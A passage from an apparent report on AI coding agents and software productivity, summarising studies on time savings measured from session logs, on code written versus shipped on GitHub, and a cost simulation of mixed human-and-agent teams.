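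METR (2026) tried to measure active time from session logs, without asking anyone. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if several agents were running. This method is simple and avoids double counting, but it counts a one-line message as ten minutes and half an hour of reading code without typing as zero.

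The study covered 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR employees in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. Dividing that estimate by the active time gave a time-savings factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. The employee with the largest savings kept at least 2.3 main agents running on average, while the others kept between 1 and 1.5.

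METR treats these figures as a loose upper bound. The language model tended to estimate longer times than people did, and nobody would have done some of the tasks without AI. People also don't code all day. Someone who codes for four hours with a fourfold time saving and spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, or 2.5 times as much. But the link with parallel agents suggests that trials in which developers do one task at a time may understate how much time agents can save.

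### Code written and code shipped

Time saved on tasks matters to a company only if it leads to more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared the two using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, before most people had such tools.

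The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three kinds of tool studied: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
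| Releases | 1.3 |

A company would report a productivity gain of 180% if it counted commits, but 30% if it counted releases. Bhati cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 agent sessions in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote was even committed.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to stages that still depend on people, such as review and release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If code output rises by a factor of *A* while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the output of that stage rises by a factor of:

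[*θ* × *A*⁻³ + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

Here *θ* measures how strongly the stage's output responds to extra code. At 0.5, for example, 1% more code yields about 0.5% more output. The exponents follow from the study's estimate of how poorly code substitutes for human effort (an elasticity of 0.25). With *θ* at 0.5, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

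The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Even without a bottleneck, lines of code can multiply because agents write longer programs, and releases may take longer to appear. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps at the start of a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule out this effect of timing by matching on the previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They could judge quality only indirectly, and their data exclude most software that companies write for internal use.

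The number of new applications increased in three of the four app marketplaces the study examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

### Simulating a mixed team

A failure that the reviewer misses adds the cost of dealing with the bug after release. Suppose a review catches 95% of failures and each escaped bug costs $1,000. Excluding the cost of the review, agent B from the first example costs $1.20 + 0.19 × $60 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $22.60 per task. Agent A costs $0.50 + 0.57 × $60 + 0.03 × $1,000 = $64.70, which is more than the $60 that a person charges.

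*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) extends this reasoning to whole teams with a simulation. People and agents in eight roles, such as writing features, fixing bugs and reviewing code, work through a series of sprints, or development periods. For each of 432 scenarios, a search program looks for the cheapest team that can keep up with the requested features.

Escaped bugs were the largest cost, ahead of salaries and tokens, and the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. An agent's ability mattered more than its token price. Teams with highly capable agents were usually cheaper than teams of people alone, while less capable agents gave no consistent advantage. With the most capable and cheapest agents, developers spent about 90% of their coding time fixing bugs.

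All of this depends on assumed inputs, including how fast people and agents complete features, how often they introduce bugs, how likely each check is to find a bug, and the costs of tokens, developers and escaped bugs. Herbold based the human figures on research into software projects and reports on developer productivity, and varied the main assumptions between scenarios. The simulation's structure also contains assumptions, such as that agents need no human supervision when they review code and that every bug left unfixed at a release reaches the users.

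Escaped bugs therefore matter partly because of the price Herbold put on them, and a team building a throwaway prototype could reasonably use a much lower one. The simulation is better suited to testing general rules about spending. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2026 that an engineer paid $500,000 should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Herbold found no single budget per developer that suited every scenario, and at realistic development speeds the cheapest teams spent more on developers than on agents.
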